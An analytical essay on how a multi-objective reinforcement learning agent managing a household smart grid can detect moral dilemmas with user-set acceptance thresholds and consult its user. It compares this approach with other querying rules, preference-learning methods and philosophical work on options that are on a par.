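During exploration, the agent collects actions and estimates how well each one serves each moral value. It then has to decide each hour whether to pick an action itself or ask its user. Asking too often burdens the user, but if the agent asks too rarely, it settles moral conflicts that the user never hears about.

### Uncertainty and conflict

An agent may need to ask a human because it doesn't know what an action will do. If it has never emptied the battery on a cold night, it has no basis for predicting the effect on comfort. Or it may know the results well, but the moral values conflict because one action keeps the inhabitants warm and another leaves more energy for the neighbours. More tries reduce the uncertainty, but even with perfect knowledge of both actions, someone still has to decide which moral value matters more. The right person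 to ask may also depend on the reason for asking, since an engineer can predict what a battery will do but has no special authority over the household's priorities.

An agent with a single reward can detect uncertainty by counting its tries or measuring how much the rewards varied. It can't detect conflict from the reward alone, because of collisions. If two actions both earn an average of 0.5, they may both score (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the user nothing to decide, or they may score (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves the user to choose between the two values. The agent's records are the same either way, so if it relies on them, it must ask the user in both cases or in neither.

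An agent that consults a human whenever two actions have similar average scores would ask a pointless question when both score (0.5, 0.5). It would also miss the conflict between (0.9, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.5), whose averages are 0.6 and 0.45.

### Why the Pareto front flags everything

Chaput started from a definition in Bonnemains's doctoral thesis, which calls a situation a dilemma if there are at least two possible decisions and all of them are unsatisfactory. To apply this to numerical scores, Chaput called an action unsatisfactory if another action scores higher on at least one moral value. For example, if one action scores (0.5, 0.5) on two moral values and another scores (1, 0), a person will regret the lower score on one of the values whichever action they choose. A dilemma is then any situation with more than one action on the Pareto front.

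In early experiments, according to *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, this definition flagged every situation. Chaput gives three causes:

- A tiny advantage is enough to keep an action on the front. [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9] doesn't dominate [0.900001, 0, 0, 0], although almost anyone would prefer it.
- The exploration profiles favour different moral values, so the actions they find rarely dominate each other.
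- Each additional moral value gives an action another chance to be better than its rivals at something.

The more moral values there are, the less likely one action is to dominate another. If scores were random and independent, the chance that neither of two actions dominates the other would be 50% with two moral values, 87.5% with four and 99.8% with ten. The agent in the 2023 paper compares 45 actions, and under the same assumption the chance that one of them is best on all four moral values would be about 1 in 91,000. Real scores aren't independent, but Chaput and colleagues still found 5 to 28 actions on the front at each step, with an average of 16.

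Ignoring very small differences would remove [0.900001, 0, 0, 0] but not the other two causes. Conflicts are also common in data for language models, and Vu and colleagues found that asking about them improves training. Paid annotators can answer thousands of such questions, but a household needs a stricter test for when to ask.

### Acceptance thresholds

Under Chaput's final definition, the agent consults the user only if no action meets the user's standards. Raw Q-values are a poor scale for setting these standards because they grow with training. In Chaput's example, an action might have a Q-value of 6 after 5,000 steps and 11 after 10,000, and a user can't tell whether 6 is good.

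The agent therefore keeps a second table, which it updates at the same time as the first. The only difference is that the reward is always 1, the maximum:

Qmax(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Qmax(s, a) + α · (1 + γ · max Qmax(s′, a′))

The values in the two tables grow together, so dividing a Q-value by the matching entry in the second table gives a share that depends much less on the length of training. A Q-value of 6 is good if a perfect action would have reached 7 (a share of 86%), but not if it would have reached 11 (55%).

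The user sets an acceptance threshold for each moral value. For example, an action may be acceptable only if it reaches at least 80% of the maximum on the first moral value and 75% on the second. If any action is acceptable, the agent acts without asking. Otherwise, the situation is a dilemma, and the agent asks for the user's judgement.

The 2023 paper also allows either-or thresholds. A user might accept at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or at least 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. The user supplies one or more lists of thresholds, and an action is acceptable if it meets every threshold in at least one list. In this example, actions scoring (0.65, 0.62) and (0.85, 0.52) are acceptable, but one scoring (0.65, 0.52) is not. No single list can express this, because any list that accepts the first two actions also accepts the third.

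The maximum in the second table may be unattainable, because it assumes a perfect reward at every step. For example, if no behaviour can score much above the 0.2 that Chaput's agents scored on environmental sustainability, a user who requires 70% will get a question every hour. Showing users the best score that any known action achieves would help them set realistic thresholds, but Chaput sees a risk that users will lower their expectations to what the machine can achieve.

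The share also doesn't show how often the agent has tried an action. Suppose the agent has tried an action once and received a reward of 0.9. If the tables start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1 and we ignore future rewards, the Q-value is 0.09 out of a possible 0.1. The share is 90%, the same as for an action that has earned 0.9 a hundred times. The thresholds therefore test for conflict, not uncertainty, and they rely on the agent having explored the actions equally beforehand. A designer could also require a minimum number of tries before an action counts as acceptable.

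In the thesis, the agent checks only the actions on the Pareto front against the thresholds, while in the 2023 paper it checks all actions. The results can differ because dominance compares raw Q-values, but the thresholds apply to shares of the maximum possible Q-values. For example, an action with Q-values of (6.5, 6.5) out of a possible 10 dominates one with (6, 6) out of a possible 7, but its shares are only 65%, compared with 86%. With thresholds of 70%, the agent in the thesis would ask a human and the agent in the paper would act. Computing the front from shares removes this discrepancy.

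### Three cases

Suppose a user requires 0.7 on both equity and well-being. The scores in the table are shares of the maximum.

| Available actions | Acceptable actions | Agent with thresholds | Agent that maximises the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.72), (0.95, 0.40) | (0.75, 0.72) | Takes (0.75, 0.72) | Takes (0.75, 0.72) |
| (0.60, 0.60), (0.95, 0.20), (0.20, 0.95) | None | Asks the user | Takes (0.60, 0.60) |
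| (0.95, 0.72), (0.72, 0.94) | Both | Takes (0.95, 0.72) | Takes (0.95, 0.72) |

In the top row, neither action dominates the other, so the agent would have asked the user under Chaput's first definition. With thresholds, it doesn't ask, because the user has already ruled out a well-being score of 0.40, however good the equity score is. The decision is sensitive to errors, though, since the agent would ask if its estimate of 0.72 fell to 0.69.

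The middle row shows the main benefit of separate scores. The compromise has the highest average, 0.6 against 0.575 for each of the other two actions, so an averaging agent takes it without telling anyone. The user never learns that each of the other actions would have served one moral value almost perfectly, and might have preferred one of them.

In the bottom row, both actions are acceptable, and Chaput's agent picks the one with the larger sum, 1.67 against 1.66. It gives up 0.22 on well-being to gain 0.23 on equity, and the user doesn't see the choice. Chaput and colleagues reply that the user has approved any such action by setting the thresholds. This is reasonable for a single hour, but if the same choice comes up every evening, the agent will put equity first all year because of a difference of 0.01. The sum then settles the trade-off, just as it would without separate scores. A designer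 could have the agent keep a list of such choices for the user to review, or ask the user once when acceptable actions differ by more than, say, 0.2 on any moral value.

The definition can also make the agent consult the user when there is nothing to decide. If an action scoring (0.65, 0.65) dominates every other action, no action is acceptable and the agent asks, but the user has only one sensible answer. It would be more useful for the agent to take that action and report that it fell short.

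### Thresholds that are too high or too low

If the thresholds are too high, the agent treats almost every situation as a dilemma and asks the user needless questions. If they are too low, it settles real dilemmas by taking the largest sum, which may not match the user's priorities. Chaput recommends erring on the high side, because needless questions are a nuisance but don't lead to unwanted actions, as badly chosen weights do.

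This argument assumes that people keep answering carefully. Someone who gets a question every hour may start choosing the first option on the screen, in which case high thresholds give the user less control than they seem to. Chaput recognises part of the problem and says that people would soon find a system unusable if it asked them at every other step.

In the only trial with a person, Chaput played the user and set the thresholds so high that the agent classed all 10,000 steps as dilemmas. Chaput answered only 42 questions because the agent reused the answers. The trial is evidence about reusing answers, but it can't show whether thresholds separate dilemmas from easy decisions, because the agent never classed a decision as easy.

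Using the same threshold for every moral value is probably a mistake, because some values are harder to satisfy than others. Adding moral values also produces more dilemmas. If an action had a 70% chance of meeting each threshold independently, it would meet all of them 24% of the time with four values and 3% with ten.

Chaput suggests that the system could learn the thresholds from dilemmas that users have already settled. A simpler first step would be to replay recorded situations before deployment and show the user how many questions a week each setting would have produced.

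### Other rules for asking

Many systems ask a human when they are uncertain which action is best. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent reviews each run and asks several trainers whether the actions it was least certain about were right or wrong. It treats each Q-value as a bell curve that narrows with more tries, and uses these curves to calculate the probability that an action is the best available. With four actions, the uncertainty score peaks at 1 when this probability is 25%, and falls to 0.22 when it is 90%. The agent also estimates how reliable each trainer is.

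Erskine and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers. In simulated diabetes treatment, one adult patient's blood sugar was in the healthy range for 88.6% of training time with the method, compared with 80.4% when the agent asked about random actions and 60.6% without feedback. In a taxi game with many good routes, the method did barely better than random questions. Erskine and colleagues suggest that uncertainty can be high simply because several actions are acceptable.

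When applied to moral values, this rule detects near-ties but misses conflicts between values. If the reward is an average, scores of (1, 0) on two values give a reward of 0.5, and scores of (0.6, 0.6) give 0.6. After enough tries, the agent becomes certain that (0.6, 0.6) is better and stops asking, although the user might disagree.

Another possible trigger is a lack of progress. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method that asks for help when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. SPARQ can ask only a limited number of questions and must wait for a period after each one. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube.

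| Rule for asking | Success | Share of question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as asking at every step, but asking at random did just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, and say that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly. Any new rule for when to ask should therefore be compared with asking at random at the same rate.

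Learning progress is also a poor guide to moral conflict. An agent's total reward can rise steadily while it learns to sacrifice equity for affordability. Chaput's deployed agent has also stopped learning, so it has no progress to monitor. During training, a designer could track the reward for each moral value separately and look for one that keeps falling as another rises.

A third approach is to weigh the expected benefit of an answer against its cost. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, applies this to an evolutionary optimiser, a program that improves a population of candidate solutions by varying and selecting them. The optimiser doesn't know how its user weighs the objectives. At each step it can test a solution, ask which of two outcomes the user prefers, or ask how much one outcome would have to change for the two to be equally good. It picks whichever has the highest ratio:

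expected improvement / cost

The improvement from a question is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user's weights. Burnat set the costs at 5 for a test, 1 for a comparison and 1.15 for an adjustment. The 1.15 comes from a study in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons. QUIVER therefore requests an adjustment only if the expected reduction in uncertainty is over 15% larger than for a comparison.

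On the hardest test problem, QUIVER's recommendations fell short of the best possible result by 2.82 on average, compared with 3.77 to 3.90 for the rival methods that only tested solutions or used one type of question. With five runs per method and standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.5, this difference could be due to chance. QUIVER adapted to simulated fatigue by asking 70 questions instead of 159 when each adjustment made the next one more demanding. Burnat notes that tired people may also answer less accurately, which weakens the case for high acceptance thresholds.

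Chaput's rule ignores how useful an answer would be, so it treats a conflict that arises once a year like one that arises every night. QUIVER's rule corrects this, but it assumes that the user has fixed weights, and it was tested only on simulated users who had them. It would also stop asking once it could predict the answer, even about matters on which people want a say. In a smart grid, the thresholds could determine which situations qualify for referral to a person, and the ratio could rank them when people have little time to answer.

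### A separate conflict detector

A defender of single rewards could object that the agent needs only an extra program to spot conflicts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, built something close to this for language models. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score. Theirs gives a range of scores, for example a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts people's choices as follows:

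P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that people will choose A 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. When people choose inconsistently between responses, the model can therefore increase those responses' standard deviations.

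The training data mixed comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness, without labelling which was which. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explained, and found a share of 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The model's output therefore did show that information was missing. Judging each response by the low end of its score range also made the model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, it scored the harmful response higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary model trained on the same mixture.

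Such a conflict detector is possible, but its output is hard to interpret. In a second version of the model, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A share of 0.53 means mixed objectives in one version and a single objective in the other, so there is no universal cut-off. A wide range doesn't show which objectives conflict, and careless raters can produce one too. Siththaranjan and colleagues also stress that the range doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data, so the agent would need a separate check for that.

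Later work has made the output more informative. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted score distribution can have several peaks, and finds that this happens more often when human raters disagree. Two peaks suggest that raters fall into two groups, whereas a single wide range could also come from noise.

Ordinary comparisons limit what any such model can learn. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous answers from people who must choose A or B. An even split could mean that everyone answers at random, that half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that nobody has a preference but the form requires an answer. They prove that no amount of this data is enough to distinguish these cases.

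Two changes to the questions solve the problem. Letting people decline to choose shows how many have no clear preference, and asking each person the same question twice shows whether their preferences are stable. When answers are evenly split, two different people disagree half the time, whether they have firm preferences or answer at random. But people who answer at random also contradict themselves half the time, while people with firm preferences never do. In simulations, only both changes together reliably showed whether to average the answers, tailor the behaviour to each person or ask further questions. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, which may not hold if people remember their first answer.

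Even a perfect detector of disagreement between people could miss conflicts between moral values and flag situations that have none. Everyone may choose comfort over equity, in which case the values conflict but nobody disagrees. People may also disagree about what is equitable when no other moral value is involved. To tell the user what is at stake, the detector needs a score on each moral value for the long-run results of every available action, which amounts to a table of Q-values for each moral value. A designer can keep these tables outside the agent but still has to build them, and they will cover only actions that an agent with a single reward chose to explore.

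### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, gives another reason for referring some choices to people, which is that the options may be on a par. Two options are on a par if they can be compared but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in law and one in graphic design. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. If someone choosing between them still has no preference after the rise, the careers were not equally good. Philosophers call this the small improvement test.

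Chang separates parity from uncertainty, incomparability and vagueness. Chang argues that it is never acceptable to toss a coin between options that are on a par, whereas in the other cases nothing about the options themselves makes this wrong. Machines should therefore recognise hard choices and leave them to people. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that ranking options that are on a par distorts people's values, and that people should settle such choices by commitment. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang means that people put themselves behind an option and so make it more valuable, which a machine can never do. Goodman (2021) likewise argues that AI cannot and should not resolve such choices. Chang now leads a publicly funded project to change how AI systems handle value-laden decisions, described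 in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

If Chang is right, a person's priorities in these cases take shape only when they choose, so their answer contributes something other than information. QUIVER's search for hidden weights would then be misguided in these cases. Chaput would also be wrong to use a sum to decide between (0.95, 0.72) and (0.72, 0.94) if the user regards the two as on a par.

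However, the acceptance thresholds don't identify options that are on a par. They trigger a question when no option is good enough, whereas parity means that no option is best. The agent would therefore ask about three unacceptable actions even if the user could easily rank them, but not about two acceptable ones that may be on a par. The Pareto front can't identify parity either, as the philosopher Kangyu Wang explains in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025). Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on a Pareto front, since the cake is better in one respect, but the choice isn't hard. Two baskets of fruit could both be on it because a shopper likes them equally or can't rank them. Wang uses the broader term "incommensurable" for options that are neither equal nor ranked, and concludes that agents built as optimisers can't recognise them.

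An agent could get around this by asking. If a user says that neither action is better, the agent could show a slightly improved version of one, say (0.97, 0.74) instead of (0.95, 0.72). If the user now prefers it, they probably thought the original actions were about equal, and the agent may choose between them at random. If they still have no preference, they face a hard choice and may want time to think. The test requires a second question, so it suits important decisions better than hourly ones.

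Parity alone doesn't justify interrupting a person. Wang compares a student of Sartre's, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for an elderly mother, with someone choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Both choices may be hard in the technical sense, but picking a holiday at random is fine. Most hourly decisions about electricity are more like the choice of holiday. Wang also criticises Chang and Goodman for not explaining what goes wrong when a machine fails to recognise a hard choice, and argues that involving people is insufficient in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, selects a path at every time step and can't wait for an answer. Chang's account therefore supports asking about serious conflicts that recur or can wait, but a designer still needs some measure of what is at stake.

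### Measuring a rule for asking

A rule for when to consult a human can miss dilemmas or ask needless questions. To count these mistakes, a designer can show users a sample of recorded situations, with the available actions and their scores, and ask which situations they would have wanted to decide themselves. Those situations count as dilemmas, whatever the thresholds imply. The sample must include situations in which the agent acted without asking, because any missed dilemmas will be among them. Users should also label some situations twice to show how consistent their answers are. Neither Chaput's thesis nor the 2023 paper reports such a test.

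The following figures are invented. A user labels 200 situations and wants to decide 40 of them. The designer tries three threshold settings.

| Threshold on every moral value | Questions | Missed dilemmas | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 6 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 110 | 1 | 71 |

Raising the thresholds from 0.6 to 0.7 prevents 12 missed dilemmas but adds 23 needless questions, or about two per dilemma caught. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 prevents five more but adds 45 needless questions, or nine per dilemma. Chaput advises erring on the high side, but this supports choosing 0.8 over 0.7 only if the user thinks a missed dilemma is at least nine times as bad as a needless question. The designer should also compare each setting with asking questions at random. Sixty random questions would catch about 12 of the 40 dilemmas, whereas the thresholds of 0.7 catch 34.

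These rates are imprecise because the sample has only 40 dilemmas. Six misses out of 40 is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 29%. Dilemmas may also be more common in the sample than in ordinary use. Suppose only 5% of situations in a real home are dilemmas, and the thresholds of 0.7 make mistakes at the same rates as in the sample. Over 10,000 hours, the agent would correctly flag 425 dilemmas and needlessly flag 1,544 other situations. That means 78% of its flags would be needless, compared with 43% in the sample.

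## Asking the question and reusing the answer

When no action meets the user's acceptance thresholds, the agent has to ask a question that the user can answer, then work out which later situations the answer covers. Chaput's agent asks for an action together with the range of situations in which to repeat it.

### What the user sees

The agent first removes every dominated action, which in the 2023 paper cuts the 45 candidates to between 5 and 28, or 16 on average. Then, if two remaining actions differ by less than 3% on each of their six quantities of energy, it drops one. Chaput and colleagues report that this leaves 2 to 7 actions, with a mean of 4. The thesis gives slightly different ranges, 8 to 25 before the second filter and 2 to 6 after it.

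The second filter compares actions by their quantities, such as energy consumed, rather than by their scores. Few people care whether a building consumes 600 or 590 watt-hours. But if two actions have almost the same scores and very different quantities, *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* treats them as different compromises that the user should see. For example, one might drain the battery while the other buys from the national grid.

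A small flaw in the filter is that the number of actions the user sees can depend on which near-duplicate the agent keeps. Suppose three actions are identical except for one quantity, which is 0.96, 0.98 or 1. The middle action is a near-duplicate of both others, but they are not near-duplicates of each other. The user sees one action if the agent keeps the middle one, but two if it keeps the first.

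The remaining actions appear in a window with several tabs. One tab describes the current situation and has sliders for setting the range of situations the answer will cover. Another plots the six quantities for each action, with a dashed line at the average of the actions on offer. A third plots each action's scores on the moral values, again with the average, and a thick line marks the theoretical maximum. The user can fill in the tabs in any order. The sliders come up first, but Chaput suspects it would be better to choose the action first, because thinking about the conflict may help people see which situations their answer applies to.

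With four actions, the user compares 24 quantities and 16 scores, then sets a lower and an upper limit for each of eleven measurements. Chaput describes the window as a prototype that would almost certainly confuse lay users.

### Marking where the answer applies

Chaput calls the range of situations a context. A context consists of limits on the eleven measurements, and a new dilemma fits it if every measurement falls within its limits. When a dilemma fits a context, the agent repeats the stored action without asking. If no context fits, it asks again.

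Chaput left this job to users after two automatic methods had failed. The first used the five exploration profiles, each of which has its own map of typical situations. Each map gives the current situation a label, and dilemmas with the same five labels went into one group. All dilemmas in a group offer the same actions, so one answer can settle them all. But dilemmas that differ in even one label fall into different groups. With 144 typical situations per map, 10,000 steps produced 1,826 groups, 55% of which occurred only once.

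The second method was a clustering algorithm called AING, which adds a dilemma to an existing group if the two are close enough and otherwise starts a new one. It created far too many groups, perhaps because successive dilemmas were so different. Chaput could have adjusted the distance measure but feared creating groups that meant nothing to anyone. Equal distances also don't matter equally to people. The difference between 2:00 and 2:01 is trivial, but if comfort drops from 50% to 49%, it might fall below what the user finds acceptable.

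Users who set the limits of a context themselves can put a sharp boundary wherever they want, but the same actions are then no longer guaranteed to be available throughout the context. The stored action may be dominated in some of the situations covered, and Chaput's agent repeats it anyway. A designer could have the agent store the scores the user saw and ask again if the action becomes dominated or its score on any moral value drops by more than, say, 0.1.

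Eleven pairs of limits also narrow a context quickly. If each pair allows 80% of situations, independently of the others, the context covers only 9% of situations. A user who wants few questions has to set most of the sliders to their full range.

Users can also set limits only on quantities the agent measures. Priorities may differ between winter and summer, but none of the eleven measurements is a date or a temperature, so a user cannot directly mark a context as "winter".

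### Forty-two questions

In the trial with Chaput as the user, 42 answers were enough for all 10,000 steps. The first context covered only one step, because most of the measurements still had their default values when the simulation began. The second covered about 400 steps and the third about 800. Questions were frequent until around step 50 and occasional after that. At one step per hour, the frequent questions would last about two days and the rest would be spread over more than a year.

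This shows that the mechanism works, but we can't learn much about the agent from the 42 questions, because the user decides how widely each answer applies. Someone who left every slider fully open would have answered only one question. Chaput doesn't report checking the more important point, whether the user would have given the same answer in the other 9,958 steps. A designer could draw 100 of those steps at random, show the user the options without the stored answer, and count the disagreements.

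The test was also unusual because its only user was one of the authors, who knew what every slider and score meant, and because high thresholds made every step a dilemma. Chaput regards such thresholds as a sort of worst case for the number of questions. The thesis also describes three scripted users, such as a "flexible ecologist" who puts sustainability first as long as comfort stays above a threshold, but it reports no results for them. Chaput and colleagues say studies with non-expert users are necessary, but none seems to have appeared since.

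### Other questions to ask

An agent can ask for something other than an action, and each kind of question puts a different burden on the person.

| The person has to | The agent learns | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an action and mark a context | What to do within that context | One author |
| Give a weight for each moral value | A complete set of priorities, if a weighted sum can express them | Randomly generated weights |
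| Say which of two runs is better | Which weights are plausible | Computer scripts |
| Move a target or a limit | Acceptable ranges and plausible weights | 21 online workers and one clinical expert |
| Name the most important objectives in order | An order, but not how much of one objective is worth how much of another | Simulated users |

Weights require the fewest answers but the most foresight. Comparing two runs is easier. An early system that learned weights in this way was *MORAL*, by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022). It first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, to which a designer can add a hand-written one. It then keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and repeats four steps:

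1. It trains for a while using the average of the weights, counting the more probable ones more heavily.
2. It picks two of its recent runs and asks a person which is better.
3. It calculates how well each set of weights would have predicted the answer.
4. It raises the probability of the weights that predicted well and lowers the rest.

The prediction uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a weighted sum of a run's scores as its total reward.

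Suppose there are only three possible sets of weights on equity and comfort, (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), and they are equally probable. Run A scores 3 on equity and 1 on comfort, and run B scores 1 and 3. Under the three sets of weights, the person would choose A with probabilities of 0.77, 0.50 and 0.23. If the person chooses A, the probabilities of the three sets become 0.51, 0.33 and 0.15, and the average weight on equity rises from 0.5 to 0.61.

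To pick a question, MORAL calculates how much probability each answer would rule out on average and uses the smaller figure as the question's score. The maximum is 0.5, when both answers seem equally likely. If one of the two runs being compared scores (3, 3) and the other (1, 1), the question scores only 0.12, because any weights would favour the first run. The rule therefore avoids obvious questions, but it also gives 0.5 to a comparison of two identical runs, which would teach the agent nothing. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which choosing questions by expected information worked better and produced easier questions.

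Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in a small grid world with six people to rescue and a fire to fight. A script answered 25 questions by choosing the run that saved more people, using time spent on the fire to break ties. The MORAL agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps fighting the fire. An older method that learns a single reward from comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 answers. MORAL had an advantage in this comparison because it also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

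In a larger delivery task, the agent matched the script's priorities more closely when MORAL chose the questions than when they were chosen at random. Replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones made the match clearly worse, but even with three tenths replaced, MORAL's questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. In another test, the script preferred runs that broke more vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer because both sets of demonstrations avoided vases. Answers only change how the agent weights the rewards it already has, so they can't add a moral value that none of those rewards contains.

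Scripted answers are consistent unless someone programs them to conflict. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a later method based on comparisons, assumes that preferences are consistent and not circular, but acknowledges that real preferences may not meet this assumption.

Active-MoSH, a system by Chen and colleagues, lets people directly state what they want from each objective, with a soft bound for a target and a hard bound for a limit. In their radiotherapy example, a clinician might aim for a bladder dose below 513 centigrays but refuse any plan above 601. In each round, the system shows a few plans and the clinician moves one bound. The system treats the new bound as a rough indication of what the clinician wants, and the plans closest to it as the most relevant. It also checks whether relaxing a limit slightly would greatly improve another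 objective, so that the clinician doesn't overlook a better plan.

In one study, 21 online workers chose magazine covers by how realistic and vivid they were. They rated this method 4.25 out of 5 for expressing what they wanted, compared with 3.20 for comparing pairs. They also trusted it more, but rated its mental effort higher, at 3.75 compared with 2.75. In a separate test, one expert planned treatment for three past patients, with 30 minutes for each. The plans averaged 1.11 with this method and 0.80 with pair comparisons, where 1 matches the plan doctors had approved. Clinicians already think in doses and limits, so a householder with a slider for equity may benefit less.

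People can also say what matters most to them in ordinary language. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, treat a request for a "cheap and clean hotel" as a ranking with price first and cleanliness second. They prove that rankings alone can't identify the best option. In their model, the probability of each ranking depends only on the differences between the weights, so weights of (1, 0) and (2, 1) produce the same rankings equally often. But if one option scores (0.9, 0.1) and another scores (0.7, 0.6), the first is better under weights of (1, 0), by 0.9 to 0.7, and the second is better under weights of (2, 1), by 2.0 to 1.9.

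They resolve this ambiguity by combining the rankings with ratings of how satisfied people were with the results. Requiring the weights to add up to one would also resolve it. Even then, someone who always says "equity, then comfort" hasn't said how much comfort they would give up for a little more equity. The system coped with some misunderstood requests, but the proofs show that no method can recover the priorities once half the rankings are scrambled. Language models played the users in the conversational tests. Each test was a series of separate choices, so the results don't cover actions with long-run consequences.

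### What one answer teaches

The same answer can lead to different behaviour depending on whether the agent remembers the chosen action or learns weights from the choice. Suppose a user requires a score of at least 0.7 for both equity and well-being. On Monday evening, the agent can take 200 or 600 watt-hours from the local plant, but neither action meets both requirements. The user chooses 200 and applies this choice to any evening, whatever the other measurements. The table lists the scores for equity first, then well-being.

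| Situation | Take 200 | Take 600 | Remembered action | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening | (0.65, 0.40) | (0.35, 0.68) | User chooses 200 | User chooses 200 |
| Thursday evening, neighbours comfortable | (0.68, 0.10) | (0.60, 0.65) | Takes 200 | Takes 600 |
| Saturday morning | (0.66, 0.38) | (0.36, 0.69) | Asks again | Takes 200 |

Monday's choice implies that the user's weight on equity is above 0.48. If the agent uses the midpoint of the remaining range, 0.74, then on Thursday taking 600 scores 0.61 and taking 200 scores 0.53. The agent with learned weights therefore switches to 600, while the agent that remembered the action takes 200 again and gives up most of the household's comfort for a tiny gain in equity. The user defined the context too broadly by ignoring how the neighbours were doing.

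On Saturday, the remembered action is safer because it can be wrong only within its own context, while learned weights can be wrong in any context. The user may want a warm house at breakfast and has said nothing about mornings, but the agent with a single set of weights applies Monday's priorities without asking.

A designer can reduce both problems by storing a reason with its context. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, by Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), a person might tell a robot to keep clear of them. A language model turns the remark into a written rule that applies only in certain conditions, such as in one type of room or when people are present. Another model converts the rules that fit the current scene into weights for the robot's navigation. The user can read and edit the rules, though either model may misinterpret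 them. Chaput suggests something similar for the smart grid, where the stored instruction could be to take whichever action is best for well-being. Unlike a remembered action, the instruction would still work if retraining replaced the available actions.

No user study seems to have measured how broadly people define contexts. The nearest evidence is from permission settings for AI assistants. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant carrying out 18 actions. One group of 35 first set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the total time, including setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a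 difference that could be due to chance. The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. If people are as reluctant to commit themselves in a smart grid, they will define narrow contexts and get far more than 42 questions.

### Answers that go stale

Even within a well-drawn context, a user may not give the same answer twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People were almost perfectly consistent in easy cases, but in controversial ones they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the case difficult or took longer over it. An agent that consults people only about dilemmas will therefore mostly ask the questions they answer least consistently.

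At those rates, about four to eight of Chaput's 42 stored answers would differ from what the user would usually say, although choices about kidneys and electricity may not be comparable. A confirmation box is unlikely to help. In the larger of the two studies, participants were asked to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Asking the same question on different days works better. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time would store the wrong one 14% of the time after one question, but only 5% of the time after a majority vote of three.

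Learned weights can also become outdated. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports that the weights explaining participants' answers varied significantly between sessions for many participants. The paper distinguishes this variation from changes in people's moral values. For example, someone may still believe in equality but apply it differently on another day.

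An agent can also expect priorities to change. In *Learning What Matters Now*, by Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), the agent treats the weights as hidden quantities that shift with the context, and keeps updating its beliefs about them. But people sometimes contradict themselves even though their views haven't changed. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers will disagree 24% of the time. When two answers conflict, the agent should therefore ask a third time before overwriting the first.

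Chaput's contexts would be easy to update, since the agent only has to change the limits or replace the action. However, the prototype has no screen for doing so. A designer could add one and give each stored answer an expiry date.

### Questions at night and tired users

Chaput's prototype waits until the user has answered, which is unworkable if a dilemma arises while the user is asleep. Chaput suggests that the agent could take a default action, either a random one or the one with the highest average score, and add the dilemma to a list for the user to settle later. No user study seems to have tested this. The default needs to be designed as carefully as the question, because it determines what the agent does in every dilemma that arises at night until the user goes through the list. If the default is the action with the highest average score, the agent acts during those hours just as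 it would with an aggregated reward. The user should therefore be able to see which default actions the agent took, and how often.

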